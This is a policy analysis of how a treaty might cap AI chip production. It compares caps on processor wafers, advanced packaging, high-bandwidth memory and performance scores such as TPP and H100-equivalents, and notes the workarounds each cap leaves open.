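The right rate also depends on the number format. Since the H100, performance per wafer has grown about 20 percent a year with 16-bit numbers, but about 46 percent a year with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia has focused on the shorter formats. Chu and colleagues explain that Rubin's matrix circuits are twice as wide as Blackwell's for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, but no wider for 16-bit.

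### Where the gain comes from

Performance per square millimetre can rise because designers fit more transistors into the same area, the transistors switch faster, or better circuits get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Analysts can separate these three causes using published transistor counts and clock speeds.

| Step | Performance per mm² | Transistor density | Clock speed | Circuit design |
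|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100, 16-bit | × 3.2 | × 1.5 | × 1.3 | × 1.7 |
| H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | × 2.1 | × 2.1 | × 1.2 | × 0.8 |
| H100 to Rubin, 8-bit | × 4.5 | × 2.1 | × 1.3 | × 1.6 |

*Circuit design is the gain left over after the other two. Rubin's 16-bit clock speed is an estimate from its rated performance.*

The largest design gain came with the H100, whose matrix circuits do twice as much per clock cycle as the A100's. Nvidia advertised the doubling in its slides for the Hot Chips conference. Rubin's figure is only 0.8 because Nvidia used many of the new transistors for something other than 16-bit arithmetic. Some went to 8-bit arithmetic, as the 8-bit row shows.

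Clock speed depends on power. Nvidia announced three versions of the same pair of Blackwell dies. According to Smith's figures, the 700-watt B100 does 1.8 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, while the version in the GB200, at about 1,200 watts, does 2.5 quadrillion. That is 39 percent more performance from the same area of silicon, although some of the gain may come from switching on more compute blocks. Rubin can draw up to 2,300 watts, roughly three times as much power per square millimetre as the A100.

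A wafer cap doesn't restrict any of this. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI labs run their GPUs below full power to get more work per watt. If wafers became scarcer than electricity, those companies would have a reason to turn the power back up, which would give them more computing from each wafer without any change in the chips.

Transistor density depends mostly on the process node, and TSMC publishes a density target for each new node. The figures below are for "chip density", which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) defines as the density of a design that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory (SRAM) and 20 percent analogue circuits.

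| Process | Compared with | Gain in chip density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3E (3 nm) | N5 (5 nm) | 1.3 | 2023 |
| N3P (3 nm, used for Rubin) | N3E | 1.04 | 2024 |
| N2P (2 nm) | N3E | 1.15 | 2026 |
| A16 | N2P | 1.07–1.10 | 2027 |
| A14 | N2 (2 nm) | 1.2 | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | about 1.06 | 2029 |

Pure logic shrinks faster than this. TSMC lists a 1.2-fold gain in logic density from N3E to N2P. The average is lower because SRAM has shrunk more slowly. Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reports that general density rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 between the 5 nm and 3 nm nodes, while the SRAM cell shrank by 5 percent in the first version of 3 nm and not at all in N3E. AI processors use a lot of SRAM, so their overall density rises less with a new node than logic density does.

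TSMC also plans a node called A12 for AI data-centre chips, with production in 2029. The company hasn't given figures, but Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 about as much as A14 does on N2. If so, a design that moved from Rubin's process to A12 would gain about 40 to 50 percent in density, or 12 to 14 percent a year. That would be slower than the growth from the A100 to Rubin, which was about 20 percent a year.

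It would be tempting to write the lower rate into a treaty, but TSMC's figures have been a poor guide to what Nvidia achieves. Smith calculates that each Blackwell die has 30 percent more transistors than the H100, with no major new node. Rubin then added another 60 percent, when TSMC's figures for the move from 5 nm to N3P suggest 35 percent at most. Part of the reason is that Nvidia moved Rubin's input and output circuits onto separate small dies, which freed space on the main ones. (The published transistor count may also include those small dies.)

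### Ways around a wafer cap

Raising yield is the simplest way to get more chips from a fixed number of wafers. A fab that raised its yield from 50 to 85 percent, the two ends of Epoch AI's range, would make 70 percent more chips per wafer. Yields often improve quickly when a process is new. SemiWiki (2024) reports that the average yield of a test memory on TSMC's 2 nm process rose from about 35 percent to 70 percent in eleven months, though a small test chip is much easier to make than an AI processor. The gain is limited because yield cannot exceed 100 percent, but a new node with a low starting yield gives a fab room to improve again.

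Companies could also sell dies that they now throw away. A die with a quarter of its compute blocks broken may not be worth packaging today, because the package would need expensive memory. It might be worth packaging if a tight wafer quota limited how many dies the company could make. Inspectors would count the same number of wafers, but total computing performance would rise, even though the extra chips would be slow.

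Smaller dies would help even more. With one defect per 10 cm² and no spare circuits, a wafer of 800 mm² dies yields about 22,000 mm² of working silicon. A wafer of 100 mm² dies yields about 55,000 mm², because less of the edge is wasted and each defect spoils a smaller piece. Spare circuits reduce that advantage from 2.5 times to about 1.5 times. Small dies also need extra circuits to communicate with each other, which would use up some of the remaining gain. AMD already builds its AI chips from small dies, and a wafer cap would encourage Nvidia to do the same.

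Stacking can make it unclear what counts as one wafer. TSMC can bond one processor die on top of another, and it plans to offer this for its A14 process in 2029. If a fab bonded two whole wafers before inspectors counted them, the inspectors would find only one. The treaty should therefore require inspectors to count each processor wafer before bonding. It should also exclude packaging and memory wafers from this count, since a single AI chip uses silicon from all three kinds.

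The most serious gap is older process nodes. A cap on wafers at 5 nm and below would leave out the 7 nm process that TSMC used for the A100. With designs as good as the A100's, it takes between six and seven 7 nm wafers to match one Rubin wafer, and better designs need fewer. According to McGuire, Huawei's 7 nm Ascend 910C has 80 percent of the rated performance of Nvidia's H200, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered only about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's comparable chips.

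The drafters could close this gap by applying the cap to AI designs at every node, but then a 7 nm wafer would use as much quota as a 3 nm one. Manufacturers would have a strong incentive to use only the newest process, and average performance per wafer would rise faster. If the treaty instead counted a wafer from an older process as a fraction of a new one, someone would have to set the conversion rate, and the obvious basis for it is performance.

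### Few fabs and good records

Counting wafers is attractive mainly because there are few fabs. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), nobody can currently build a secret fab for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. The argument is somewhat weaker for older nodes, which more companies can run.

Fabs also track their wafers closely, because an advanced wafer sells for close to $20,000 and a mix-up at one step can ruin it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes building on these records with documents that follow components through the supply chain, backed by cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits in the fabs.

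The count would have to track each wafer by its identity number. If wafers were counted only at the factory door, one that passed through two buildings could be counted twice or not at all. SemiAnalysis reports that an overhead track carries wafers between two plants belonging to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The Decoder reports that TSMC has moved some steps of its 3 nm process to other plants to increase output.

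Outsiders can already check wafer totals without entering a fab. Epoch AI divided TSMC's published revenue for each process by an estimated price per wafer and calculated that TSMC shipped 244,000 wafers at 3 nm in the first quarter of 2025 and 400,000 in the fourth. SemiAnalysis estimated 215,000 and 385,000. The two sets of estimates for 2025 differed by at most about 13 percent, so a large undeclared increase in production would probably show up in TSMC's accounts.

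The accounts are less useful for working out how many wafers are used for AI chips. Epoch AI estimated the four AI chip designers' share of advanced wafers in 2025 at about 12 percent in one analysis and 10 percent in another. Both estimates depend on die sizes and yields that the companies don't disclose. The difference of two percentage points is about 75,000 wafers, enough for 1.6 million Rubin packages.

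## Counting advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

A regulator could cap a scarcer input instead of processor wafers. Nearly every leading AI chip needs advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and phone makers use hardly any of either. A cap on one of them would fall mostly on AI chips, so inspectors would not have to separate AI wafers from other wafers.

### How CoWoS joins processors and memory

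CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, the order of the assembly steps. TSMC starts with a wafer of interposers, thin layers that carry wiring. It places finished processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on each interposer, cuts the wafer into pieces, and mounts each piece on a substrate that connects it to the server's circuit board. The interposer is necessary because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the processor and its memory, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains.

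If this process fails, TSMC has to throw away the processor dies and the memory along with the interposer. That now happens rarely. In *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, Chen (2026) reports a yield above 98 percent.

The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer, which the industry measures in reticles. One reticle is about 858 square millimetres, the lithography limit for a single die. An H100 needs about two reticles for its processor and memory, and a B200 about 3.3. TSMC already mass-produces five-reticle packages and is developing nine- and 14-reticle versions, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of the company's October earnings call.

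| Interposer size (reticles) | Example | Packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | H100, H200 | 29 |
| 3.3 | B200, B300 | 16 |
| 5 | Largest in mass production | 12 |
| 9 | In development | 5 |
| 14 | In development | 2 |

*Calculated for square interposers in straight rows on a wafer with 294 mm of usable width. Real layouts will differ slightly.*

The largest packages waste most of the wafer because square pieces fit badly into a circle. A wafer holds only two 14-reticle packages, which cover 35 percent of its usable area. TSMC is therefore working on a version that uses panels, called CoPoS, and *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) says the company is accelerating that work. A square panel as wide as a wafer would hold four of these packages. If a treaty capped "packaging wafers", TSMC could argue that panels didn't count.

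### How HBM is made, and by whom

An HBM stack is made of DRAM dies, the same basic type of memory that PCs and phones use. The manufacturer etches vertical channels through each die and fills them with copper, so that power and data can pass through the whole stack. It then thins the dies and bonds eight or twelve of them together, one above another.

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM. SK hynix had nearly 60 percent of the market by revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판*.

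With so few suppliers, a regulator could count stacks as they leave the plants. Its definition of high-bandwidth memory could draw on US export rules, which IFP summarises. One of their tests for advanced DRAM is whether a die has more than 3,000 of the vertical copper channels, which ordinary PC memory lacks.

### What limited output in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

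The estimate starts with the number of chips each company sold, mostly inferred from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies those sales by the wafer area, packaging area and memory that each chip requires. It shifts the results back by eight to ten weeks, since factories use the components before the chip is sold, and adds chips still in stock. It then divides the totals by the estimated world supply. This version gives slightly lower shares, 90 percent of HBM and 87 percent of CoWoS.

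The two high percentages are different kinds of evidence. For CoWoS, Epoch AI divided the four companies' use by production capacity, so a share near 100 percent means that the lines were full. The companies used 98 percent of capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the four companies' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025.

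For HBM, Epoch AI calculated the four companies' share as a fraction of the market's value, which was about $35 billion in 2025. That share reached 97 percent in the last quarter, but a share of sales doesn't show whether the factories could have made more. SK hynix and Micron had sold out their production for the year, which is better evidence of a shortage.

Processors were also in heavy demand, but AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, whereas getting more HBM or packaging usually required new production lines.

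Outside estimates agree fairly well with these numbers. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of HBM at 69 percent, and the market research firm TrendForce puts it at 68. Epoch AI estimates AMD's use of CoWoS at 55,000 wafers, compared with the bank JP Morgan's estimate of 52,000. The agreement is reassuring, although analysts often rely on the same company reports and industry rumours.

### What limits output in late 2026

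By the autumn of 2026, AI chip designers were short of both manufacturing and packaging capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that demand exceeded supply for TSMC's two newest processes and for its packaging.

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. In June 2026, TrendForce (2026) relayed an estimate that TSMC's capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 in 2026, with outside packaging companies adding another 50,000 to 60,000. Epoch AI uses a lower range of 90,000 to 110,000 for TSMC at the end of 2026.

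Even that expansion hasn't met demand. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. But the shortage may be easing. In its report, TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20 percent in June to about 10 percent by the end of the year.

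Memory supply looks tighter. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. The company described its DRAM and HBM production as effectively sold out through 2029. It expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports.

Customers may order more than they need when they expect to receive only part of their order. Wei made a similar point about TSMC's own customers, joking that "all the truth together is not a truth." The claim that demand is twice supply therefore probably overstates demand, though SK hynix asks for deposits on its long-term contracts.

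Customers' choices about memory are harder to exaggerate. SK hynix says some are switching from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks so that they can build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. They would have little reason to accept less memory per chip if packaging were the main constraint.

A rough calculation supports this. If TSMC packaged 130,000 wafers a month, all with chips the size of a B200 and 288 gigabytes of memory per chip, it would need about 7 billion gigabytes of HBM a year. Customers spent $35 billion on HBM in 2025, which would have bought 2.3 to 2.9 billion gigabytes at $12 to $15 each, Epoch AI's price range for an older generation. Newer HBM costs more, so they probably got less. Some packages carry less than 288 gigabytes, but HBM output would still have to grow very quickly to match TSMC's packaging capacity.

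Memory was therefore probably the main limit in late 2026, followed closely by packaging and 3 nm wafers. The order could change again within a year. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* that TSMC expects its supply to be even tighter in 2027.

### From packaging and memory to computing

A regulator can convert each type of cap into a number of chips with simple division:

chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

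chips = HBM stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per package

chips = gigabytes of HBM × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per package

At a yield of 98 percent, for example, 100,000 packaging wafers are enough for 2.8 million H100s or 1.6 million B200s.

The table below compares how quickly each cap comes to allow more computing. Each cap is set at the level needed to make one million H100s, ignoring packaging losses: about 34,500 packaging wafers, five million memory stacks or 80 million gigabytes of memory. The other rows show how much computing manufacturers could produce under the same cap if they made only the chip in that row.

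| Chip | Cap on chips | Cap on packaging wafers | Cap on HBM stacks | Cap on gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (5 stacks, 80 GB) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H200 (6 stacks, 141 GB) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B200 (8 stacks, 192 GB) | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| B300 (8 stacks, 288 GB) | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Rubin (8 stacks, 288 GB) | 4.0 | 1.7–2.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

*Millions of H100-equivalents, using dense 16-bit performance. The range for Rubin assumes an interposer of between 3.3 and 5 reticles.*

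From the H100 to Rubin, computing per packaging wafer grew by 14 to 22 percent a year, about as fast as computing per processor wafer. Computing per stack of high-bandwidth memory grew by 26 percent a year, and computing per gigabyte by only 3 percent.

The gigabyte looks like an excellent unit on these numbers, but only because designers chose to add memory almost as fast as computing power. The H100, however, has three times the A100's 16-bit performance with the same 80 gigabytes. If a treaty capped gigabytes, designers would have a strong reason to put less memory in each package. A Rubin with 8-layer stacks would have 192 gigabytes instead of 288, and the cap would allow 1.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.1 million.

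A cap on stacks would push designers the other way, towards taller and faster stacks. These have improved quickly even without a cap.

| Chip | HBM generation | Gigabytes per stack | Terabytes per second per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM3 | 16 | 0.7 |
| H200 | HBM3E | 24 | 0.8 |
| B300 | HBM3E | 36 | 1.0 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 36 | 2.75 |

*Rubin's bandwidth is Nvidia's announced figure.*

HBM4 has twice as many data connections per stack as HBM3E, and the industry standard allows up to 16 layers and 64 gigabytes. 董 mentions media reports that Nvidia has lowered its bandwidth target for HBM4 to ease the shortage, so some Rubins may be slower than announced. Even at 2 terabytes per second, each stack would have twice the bandwidth of a stack in a B300. SK hynix expects to fit more memory on each die in the next version, HBM4E, which would make up for much of the capacity lost by using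 8 layers instead of 12. If each die held 4 gigabytes instead of 3, an 8-layer stack would hold 32 gigabytes, 11 percent less than a 12-layer stack today.

Regulators could avoid having to account for stack height by counting the DRAM dies inside the stacks. Cutting each stack from 12 dies to eight would then free a third of the quota for other chips, so total computing could still rise.

### Would 100,000 H200s cost 75,000 B200s?

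In its report on H200 sales to China, IFP estimated that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. The two chips use the same kind of memory, 8-layer HBM3E, but an H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight. The memory for 100,000 H200s is therefore enough for 75,000 B200s.

The loss in computing would be larger than the gain. Those 75,000 B200s would have about 1.7 times the total 8-bit performance of the 100,000 H200s.

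The memory figures support the claim that the stacks are interchangeable. At 3 gigabytes per die, an 8-layer stack holds 24 gigabytes, so eight stacks hold 192 gigabytes, the B200's capacity. Six stacks hold 144 gigabytes, just above the 141 that Nvidia advertises for the H200.

But the estimate also assumes that memory makers can't increase production at all, and that HBM is the bottleneck for B200s. IFP calls the result a maximum, and a different bottleneck would give a lower number. The packaging wafers for 100,000 H200s could hold about 55,000 B200s, and the processor dies, at two per B200, would be enough for about 50,000 if the factories could switch freely between the two designs.

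The number of chips displaced also depends on which chip would be made instead. Nvidia has moved on to the B300 and Rubin, which use 12-layer stacks. Nvidia can't put an H200's stacks into these chips, though SK hynix and Micron could use the same DRAM production lines for either kind. An H200 contains 48 HBM3E dies and a B300 contains 96, so 100,000 H200s would displace only 50,000 B300s if the number of DRAM dies were the limit. Those B300s would have about 1.3 times the combined 16-bit performance of the H200s.

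IFP cites some direct evidence of displacement: reports that Nvidia moved production capacity from H200s to Rubins in March 2026 while it waited for China to approve imports. These reports support the general argument better than they support the exact figure of 75,000. The estimate also applies only to new production, and Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025.

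By the same arithmetic, a worldwide cap on memory would lead manufacturers to stop making H200s, because each stack would provide more computing performance in a newer chip.

### Chips that would escape the count

Processors that keep all their data in on-chip SRAM, such as Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, need neither HBM nor CoWoS, so a cap on stacks, gigabytes or packaging wafers would not limit their number. Cerebras, an American company, makes such a processor from almost an entire wafer. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would use 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems, installed in stages through 2028. Based on Nvidia's figures for Rubin, that much power could run about 300,000 Rubin packages.

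Plans like this show that buyers take such chips seriously, but not how many have shipped. Epoch AI's component estimates aren't enough to determine that number, because they cover only four designers and end in 2025, before Nvidia launched its LPU.

SRAM chips hold very little data. A Cerebras processor, which takes up a whole wafer, has 44 gigabytes of memory, not much more than a single HBM stack in a Rubin. A rack of 256 LPUs has 128 gigabytes, less than half as much as one Rubin package. Large models therefore need many of these chips, and new process nodes won't help much because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking.

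Ordinary memory is a more practical substitute. Nvidia's Rubin CPX uses graphics memory, and Qualcomm announced an accelerator card for 2026 with 768 gigabytes of LPDDR, the memory in phones and thin laptops. Intel announced a data-centre GPU with 160 gigabytes of LPDDR and planned to send customers samples in the second half of that year. Samples come well before mass production, so these chips probably made up a small part of the AI computing power shipped in 2026.

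Ordinary memory is slower than HBM, so the processor has to wait for data on many tasks. Ordinary memory is also much easier to make. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard PC memory. If a treaty limited HBM, memory makers could use the freed capacity to make far more gigabytes of graphics or laptop memory than they lost in HBM.

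A cap on packaging would also have gaps. Intel's EMIB joins dies with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate, so there is no wafer of interposers to count. Intel has used EMIB in its own processors for years, but IFP noted in March 2026 that it wasn't yet relieving the CoWoS shortage. A newer version, EMIB-T, is attracting interest, and Wei told analysts in July that TSMC welcomed the alternative because it would help sell more processor wafers.

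TSMC is no longer the only company that does CoWoS packaging. Industry sources told IFP that the American company Amkor was packaging most of the H200s meant for China, using TSMC's technology under an agreement. A treaty would have to cover every process that joins AI processors to memory, regardless of its name or who runs it.

### Whether a capped bottleneck stays a bottleneck

Packaging and memory limit AI chip production today because demand has grown faster than factories can expand. A cap would make the shortage permanent, and companies would try harder to avoid it.

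Companies already work around temporary shortages. Customers have reduced the number of memory layers, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, describes orders moving to other chip factories and packaging companies. These changes happened while everyone expected TSMC and the memory makers to add capacity. If companies knew the law would prevent that expansion, they could justify much larger investments in chips that don't need the capped input.

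A cap on CoWoS alone would probably fail within a few years, because alternatives exist and packaging lines are quick to build compared with chip factories. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gives delivery times of seven to nine months or more for the equipment. A cap on all advanced packaging would last longer, but inspectors would have to visit many more companies and compare wafers with panels and bridges.

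HBM should remain a bottleneck for longer. A new memory factory takes years to build, only three companies have much experience with the technology, and no other memory combines so much capacity with so much speed. Developers who need both, especially to train and run the largest models, would find HBM hard to replace. But the cap would have less effect on smaller models and on work that suits SRAM or laptop memory, and those uses could take up a growing share of the world's processor wafers.

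Buyers could also stockpile HBM before the cap took effect, because the stacks are small and easy to store. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped around seven million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, the month the United States restricted such sales. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so seven million would be enough for about 1.75 million chips.

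## Scoring a chip by its peak performance

A cap on computing performance needs a score for every chip model. The regulator multiplies each model's score by the number made and limits the total. Peak performance is the easiest score to use because anyone who knows a chip's design can calculate it. An H100 has 132 working compute blocks, and each can do 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, that comes to 989 trillion operations per second.

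Two scores based on peak performance are already in use. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), and Epoch AI measures the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents.

### Total processing performance

The US Commerce Department's export-control agency decides which chips need an export licence. The current formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

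TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula doubles the rate because the multiplication and the addition count as two operations on a datasheet. The advertised speed already includes this doubling, so someone working from a datasheet can just multiply that speed by the bit length, which is the length of the longer number in the multiplication.

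An H100 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. With 8-bit numbers it does twice as many operations, 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. Many chips follow this pattern, and for them it makes no difference which format the regulator uses.

A chip's TPP is its highest score across number formats. Nvidia's Rubin scores 64,000 with 16-bit numbers and about 140,000 with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is at least about 140,000. The formula uses dense performance.

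When a chip has several processor dies, the regulator adds up their scores. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the same applies to a circuit board with several packages, which counts as one item because the export rules define an integrated circuit very broadly. If the scores weren't added up, a company could split a powerful processor into small pieces that each fell below the licensing threshold.

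The board rule would be less necessary under a cap on total TPP. Two dies add the same amount to the total whether they share a package or not, so it wouldn't matter whether Nvidia called a B200 one GPU or two. Grouping would affect only whether a small chip was covered.

The treaty would still have to specify when to score a chip. CSET notes that a die can have a higher TPP on the wafer than in the finished package, because manufacturers switch off some circuits during testing and packaging. If all 144 compute blocks on an H100 die were switched on at the same clock speed, its TPP would be about 17,300, or 9 percent higher. Scoring finished packages avoids counting circuits that buyers can't use, provided nobody can switch them back on.

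### Same score, different memory

The H200 has the same peak performance as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832. TPP does not account for the H200's better memory, which Epoch AI describes as the main difference between the two chips. That memory lets the H200 hold larger models and work faster on tasks that depend on moving data.

US regulators have since added a memory limit in one case. Officials used to presume that they would refuse applications to export chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now consider each application individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The policy also sets other conditions, including a limit on the number of chips.

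AMD's MI325X only just qualifies. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives its peak 16-bit performance as 1,300 trillion operations per second, which makes its TPP 20,800, about 1 percent below the limit. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 4,800 for the H200.

The same policy requires an independent US laboratory to check each shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory can test a representative sample, and must confirm the TPP and the memory and connection speeds. A production cap could use similar checks, which would matter more there because a manufacturer that understated its chips' scores by 10 percent could make 11 percent more chips.

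### Why regulators added performance density

The original October 2022 rule applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed chips for China with slower connections. In October 2023, regulators removed the connection test and lowered the TPP threshold to 1,600 for some chips.

On its own, the lower threshold would have covered too much. CSET says it would have included gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, which the government didn't want to control. Regulators therefore added a second measure:

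performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means processes of about 16 nm and below. On-chip memory counts towards the area, but separate memory stacks don't. An H100 has a die area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4, compared with 6.0 for the A100.

A data-centre chip now needs a full licence for export to China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lighter procedure applies to some less dense chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 still uses the legal category that contains the full-licence chips.

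The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop buyers from getting around the controls with a larger number of small data-centre chips. Nvidia's L4, for example, has a TPP of only about 1,940, far below 4,800, but eight L4s have nearly the same combined score as an H100. The L4's area is only about 295 square millimetres, so its density is 6.6 and it needs a full licence.

The V100, Nvidia's flagship from 2017, has a slightly higher TPP than the L4, at 2,000. But its die is almost three times as large, so its density is only about 2.5 and the rule doesn't cover it. Regulators had little reason to worry about the V100, since a data centre of V100s would use far more electricity than one with the same total TPP in L4s.

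Density would matter less in a production cap. If the cap limits total TPP and covers the L4, eight L4s use about as much of the quota as one H100, and a manufacturer gains nothing by making small chips. Density could still help the drafters decide which chips to cover, but it shouldn't affect how much quota a covered chip uses, because an old, inefficient chip with a TPP of 2,000 can do as much arithmetic as a new one with the same score.

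### H100-equivalents

TPP figures mean little to most people. A total of 16 billion could be a small data centre or the output of a whole country. (It is about a million H100s.) Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses a more familiar unit, the H100-equivalent:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit performance ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second

Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI uses 8-bit performance because it believes the major labs now train models in 8-bit formats and these formats are also common for running finished models. By this measure, a Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

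| Chip | Peak 16-bit performance | Peak 8-bit performance | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 125 | 63 | 2,000 | 0.03 |
| Nvidia L4 | 121 | 242 | 1,940 | 0.12 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | 5,000 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989.5 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 2,600 | 20,800 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | at least 140,000 | 8.8 |

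*Performance in trillions of dense operations per second. Most figures are rounded.*

For most of these chips, the two scores are the same measure in different units. Dividing the B200's TPP by the H100's gives 2.3, which is also the number of H100-equivalents in a B200. Epoch AI notes that the choice between the scores usually doesn't matter, because a chip can generally do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

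The V100 is an exception because its matrix circuits can't process 8-bit numbers, so it uses slower, ordinary circuits for them. It ranks just above the L4 by TPP but counts as only about a quarter of an L4 in H100-equivalents.

That difference no longer matters for the V100, which is obsolete. But under a cap in H100-equivalents, a manufacturer could design a new chip with very fast 16-bit circuits and hardly any 8-bit performance. The chip would use little of the quota but could still train large models. TPP prevents this by using the number format in which each chip scores highest.

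The term "H100-equivalent" also has no fixed meaning outside Epoch AI's data. A Rubin is worth four H100s by 16-bit performance and more than twice as many by 8-bit performance. If Plan A's US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents were filled entirely with Rubins, it would allow 1.25 billion packages by the 16-bit measure or about 570 million by the 8-bit one. A treaty that used the unit would need to state the number format and the H100's performance.

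### Earlier scores for computers

Governments scored computers for export control long before they worried about AI chips. In the 1990s the United States and its allies used composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, it gave more weight to operations on longer numbers. A 64-bit operation counted in full, and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds.

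In 1996 the United States allowed companies to sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without an individual licence. Faster processors soon brought ordinary business machines close to the limit. The government raised the limit in five steps between 1999 and 2002, to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 level.

In 2006 regulators replaced this score with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). It counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The total is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The control threshold began at 0.75 weighted teraflops. By 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters could ship computers of up to 70 weighted teraflops to most countries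 without a licence.

That is a 93-fold increase in 17 years, or about 31 percent a year, close to the 36 percent a year that Epoch AI found for the 16-bit performance of AI hardware. In practice, the regulators raised the threshold at about the pace of technical progress, although they had no rule that tied the two together.

The 2006 score was designed for scientific computing, which needs very precise numbers, so it is a poor measure of AI chips. Nvidia's B300 would rank far below the older H100 because Nvidia removed most of the newer chip's 64-bit performance. TPP could become outdated in the same way if AI developers moved to a kind of arithmetic that the formula handles badly, so a treaty should specify who can change the formula and how.

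### Why thresholds tighten and caps loosen

As technology improves, a treaty's fixed cap on the number of chips becomes more lenient, but a fixed threshold that determines which chips the treaty covers becomes stricter. More ordinary chips reach the threshold, and the treaty then restricts products its drafters never had in mind.

Suppose a treaty covers every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 and allows the world to make one million covered chips a year. An ordinary desktop processor starts with a TPP of 1,000 and a leading AI chip with 16,000, and both figures rise by 36 percent a year.

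| Year | TPP of desktop processor | Covered by the treaty? | TPP of AI chip | Computing in one million AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | No | 16,000 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2,500 | No | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6,300 | Yes | 101,000 | 6.3 |

*Computing relative to year 0.*

By year six, the treaty is too loose for AI chips and far too strict for desktop computers, even though its text hasn't changed. Manufacturers can make AI chips with more than six times as much computing performance as at the start, but desktop processors now count toward the same quota. If the world makes 50 million desktop processors a year, the treaty forbids nearly all of them.

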